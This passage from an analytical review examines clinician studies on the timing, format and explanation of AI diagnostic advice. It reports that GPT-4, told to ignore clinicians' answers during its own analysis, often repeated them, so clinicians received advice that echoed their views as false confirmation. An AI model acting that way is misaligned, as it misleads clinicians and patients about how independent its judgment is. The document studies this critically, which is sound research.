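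The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. A physician could ignore the AI completely and still meet this definition. If that physician is right 11.5% of the time and the AI is wrong in two cases, the physician has a 78% chance of getting both wrong and being labelled deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects a lack of knowledge, which may help explain why participants classed as deferential also did worse before they saw any AI advice.

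A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that experience reduces reliance on advice, but does not yet support the prediction that experience changes which cues work. Of the four explanations, GPT-4V's helped lay people most and physicians least. Experience might account for this difference, but the two groups did different tasks, and the physicians' results did not differ significantly between explanations.

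The physicians' confidence gives some support to another prediction, that a cue can change confidence without changing the decision. Confidence rose significantly with heat maps and GPT-4V explanations, although neither improved accuracy more than the diagnosis alone did. Confidence was also more strongly correlated with accuracy with GPT-4V's explanations (0.49) than without AI (0.08). But the physicians also received a diagnosis, which changed many of their decisions, so the experiment does not show what an explanation would do by itself.

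All four forms supported the AI's diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether a surprising cue has more effect than a confirming one, or whether a cue can push doctors away from what the AI implies.

### Why explanations seemed to help only the radiologists

Written reasoning was the most helpful format for the radiologists in Spitzer's study and the least helpful for the primary care physicians in Xu's. The radiologists were working in their specialty, interpreting scans with a short patient history, while the primary care physicians had only a photograph, often of a disease they would normally refer to a dermatologist.

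A radiologist can check an AI's reasoning against the history and the scan. For example, if GPT-4's output includes the fact that a patient has been blind in one eye for years, the radiologist can find that in the description. But a primary care physician who reads that a rash is typical of Lyme disease may not know enough about similar rashes to judge the claim. In Zewe's article, the lead author, Orson Xu, says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, but this seems doubtful for physicians whose own first diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times in ten.

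The content of the explanations probably matters more. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 produce its reasoning and diagnosis together, which made its diagnoses slightly more accurate. In Xu's experiment, GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis that another program had already made, so its explanation could persuade a physician but could not improve the advice.

The studies agree more closely when we compare only cases where the advice was equally good. Xu and colleagues found no significant benefit from a written explanation over a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning in the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or wrong. Both results are imprecise enough to be compatible with a small benefit. In Xu's experiment, the confidence interval for the written explanation runs from 20.7 points worse than the diagnosis alone to 4.4 points better.

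A better test would give radiologists and primary care physicians the same diagnoses, right and wrong, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each group would need cases it could diagnose correctly about half the time unaided, so that its accuracy could rise or fall.

### Advice before or after a first diagnosis

If the prediction about timing is right, a wrong diagnosis from an AI should do more harm when a doctor sees it before forming an impression than after. The Imperial College simulation could not test this, because its physicians always prescribed before seeing the AI's advice.

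Xu and colleagues assigned some participants to answer with the AI's prediction in view, then again after it had disappeared. The others answered alone, then again with the AI. The same image programs made the predictions in both orders, so the advice was equally accurate.

Final accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the AI came first. Among physicians, it was 2.0 points lower with the AI first, with an interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher. But according to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both physicians and lay people. The share of deferential participants also tended to be larger when the AI came first, with the largest increase, 19 points, among physicians who saw GPT-4V's explanation.

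This fits the prediction that early wrong advice does more harm, but the evidence from physicians is thin. They were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference is less of a problem here because random assignment should make the groups similar in knowledge. However, the orders differed in more than timing, because only participants who had first answered alone could still see the AI's advice when they gave their final answer.

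Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of the order in which AI advice is presented. The participants were 70 US clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a partner in diagnosis. It gave its own analysis of a case, compared this with the clinician's, and listed points for and against each diagnosis. The clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each, they had to give three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then a final diagnosis and the next steps.

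In one group, clinicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the other, they first answered using their usual resources, such as medical reference websites, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% |
| AI after the clinician's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the clinician's own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

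Scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (3.0 points, interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, a significant difference.

In this study, the order in which the clinician and the AI answered changed the AI's advice. Clinicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the system along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore those answers during its own analysis, but it often repeated them. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases where the clinician went first and 3% of cases where the AI went first.

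Clinicians who answered first therefore tended to receive advice that added less to what they already thought. They might also have mistaken this repetition for confirmation, as a doctor might when a sepsis score reflects their own suspicion. The advantage of seeing the AI first could be due to better advice as much as better timing. Everett and colleagues also do not report how often each group followed the AI's errors, so their trial cannot show whether wrong advice is more harmful when it comes early, or whether timing affects different kinds of cue differently.

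The trial shows that consulting the AI late can still change decisions, sometimes for the worse. Among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared giving clinicians AI advice from the start with giving it after they had made their own diagnosis. The AI program, PULSE, combines a 32-billion-parameter medical language model with searches of published research. Its first diagnosis was correct in 57% of 82 difficult cases of hormone disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then reviewed PULSE's output and revised their answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.1,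 to mark the answers.

Specialists who saw PULSE's output afterwards got 48% to 56% of their final first-choice diagnoses right. Those who had it from the start got 45% to 60% right, and the residents got 49% to 62%. Accuracy was similar, but the physicians who saw the output afterwards followed PULSE's pattern of successes and failures more closely. Only one of the two, physician or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of their cases, compared with 12% to 37% when physicians had the output from the start.

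This appears to contradict Xu's finding that people defer more when the AI comes first. It fits better with Rader and colleagues' experiments, in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion ended up further from that advice. One possible reason is that Huang's specialists concentrated on the AI's output because it was the only new material when they returned to cases they had already finished. Those who had the output from the start were still reading the case and may have treated the AI as one source among several.

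The comparison is too weak to overturn the prediction about early wrong advice. Only 11 physicians took part, and the two groups were separate cohorts with different experience. Physicians' close agreement with PULSE also does not show that it misled them, because a specialist who corrects an error by adopting its diagnosis agrees with it too. The five specialists corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors after seeing the output.

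### Early lists for general practitioners

Researchers were studying when to offer diagnostic suggestions well before doctors began using language models. Kostopoulou's *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* describes a randomised trial with general practitioners in the UK and a second one that repeated the test in Greece.

In the UK trial, 297 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients on a computer, asking for whatever information they wanted. One group first saw a list of possible diagnoses, based only on the patient's record and main complaint. A second group asked their questions and gave a diagnosis before they saw a list. A third group saw no list. The listed diagnoses came from DXplain, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine.

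| When GPs saw the list | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Before asking questions | 69% |
| After giving a diagnosis | 65% |
| Never | 63% |

In the UK, GPs who received an early list of suggestions were significantly more accurate than those who received no list. A late list did not significantly improve accuracy. In Greece, GPs were also more accurate with early suggestions than with none. But the four-point difference between early and late lists in the UK is not strong evidence that timing matters.

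The two lists also differed in content. The early list contained 17 diagnoses on average, while the late list left out any diagnosis that the GP's questions had already ruled out. If anything, this should have made the late list more useful.

These trials give the best support so far for the prediction that naming an option helps mainly before a doctor has settled on an answer. The diagnoses appeared in random order and none was marked as better than the others, so GPs had no recommendation to follow. If advice worked only because doctors rely on it, the list should have had no effect. GPs might still have taken a place on the list as a mild endorsement, but that would not have helped them choose among the 17 diagnoses.

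The lists always included the correct diagnosis, which a real program's lists would not. This may help explain why they worked when Spitzer's did not. Spitzer's lists, which GPT-4 generated, omitted the correct diagnosis in four of 20 cases. They also ranked the options for radiologists who already had the whole case in front of them.

Kostopoulou's team then tested early suggestions in a more realistic setting. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs saw patients played by actors, and the list of suggestions now appeared in their medical records software. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that the GPs diagnosed 58% of patients correctly with the tool and 50% without it. The tool reordered its list as the GP entered more symptoms, so this result reflects all the suggestions the GPs saw, not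 only the first list.

It is unclear how the lists helped. GPs in the UK trial did not ask measurably more questions when they had a list, and the three online experiments on early lists found no clear effect on information-gathering either. These results do not support the idea that a cue leads doctors to gather more information. A list may instead supply a diagnosis that the GP would not have thought of, which could then affect how they interpret the answers to their usual questions.

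The UK result also raises a doubt about a proposal in Zewe's article that users should commit to a diagnosis before seeing other conditions to consider. This might protect them from an AI's errors, but it closely resembles the late list, which produced no significant improvement.

### Conversation with a language model

When doctors converse with an AI, they each decide what to ask, so no two receive quite the same advice. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians use a language model to work through two cases based on real patient records. One patient was a 67-year-old with a kidney transplant who had septic shock, fluid in the lungs and failing kidneys. As with Richard Sullivan, choosing a treatment involved several risks at once.

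The clinicians mostly used the model to look things up. They asked for facts such as a drug's dose or side effects in 86% of encounters, and in 70% they scanned the reply for what they wanted instead of reading it through. They used the model this way even though they described the case in detail in 82% of encounters, which gave it enough information for a fuller discussion. One clinician said they deliberately kept the model focused because it otherwise gave them too much.

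One clinician worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud, then asked the model how to adjust the vancomycin dose for a patient with poor kidney function. The reply also suggested alternative treatments, with reasons. The clinician found the dose, stopped reading and dismissed the rest. This fits the prediction that naming an option has little effect once a doctor has a workable plan. But this is only one clinician, and anyone short of time might do the same.

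Everett and colleagues found a similar reluctance to converse. After the required exchange, a third of the clinicians who had answered first typed nothing more to the AI, as did 11% of those who saw its analysis first. All the silent clinicians who had answered first still changed their answers after reading the AI's analysis, so advice can affect clinicians who don't discuss it.

Some clinicians did challenge the system. One pointed out that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and GPT-4 corrected the error.

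How clinicians and AI exchange their analyses may matter more than access to a chat program. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as an earlier randomised study in which ordinary access to GPT-4 brought physicians no significant benefit. They attribute their better results to a system that compared its analysis with the clinician's. This is plausible, because GPT-4 alone and clinicians using only their usual resources each scored almost the same in both studies. But the comparison between studies was not randomised, and the later participants had more experience with AI (8% had never used generative AI, against 32% in the earlier study).

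Rahdari and colleagues also changed how clinicians used the model partway through their study. The first seven clinicians used it however they liked. For one case, the researchers asked the other five to write a note to a specialist, as they might at work, and give it to the model, which played the specialist. These clinicians engaged more deeply with the model's reasoning. The researchers then showed clinicians mock-ups of other displays, including one that drew the path to a treatment and showed why the AI had ruled out the alternatives. Clinicians found reasoning easier to inspect and criticise in this form than in paragraphs.

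These results suggest that clinicians can use the same model like a reference book or like a colleague, depending on how they approach it. But the study included five people and changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the note, the role or the closer guidance caused the difference. It also did not measure whether deeper engagement led to better treatment decisions.
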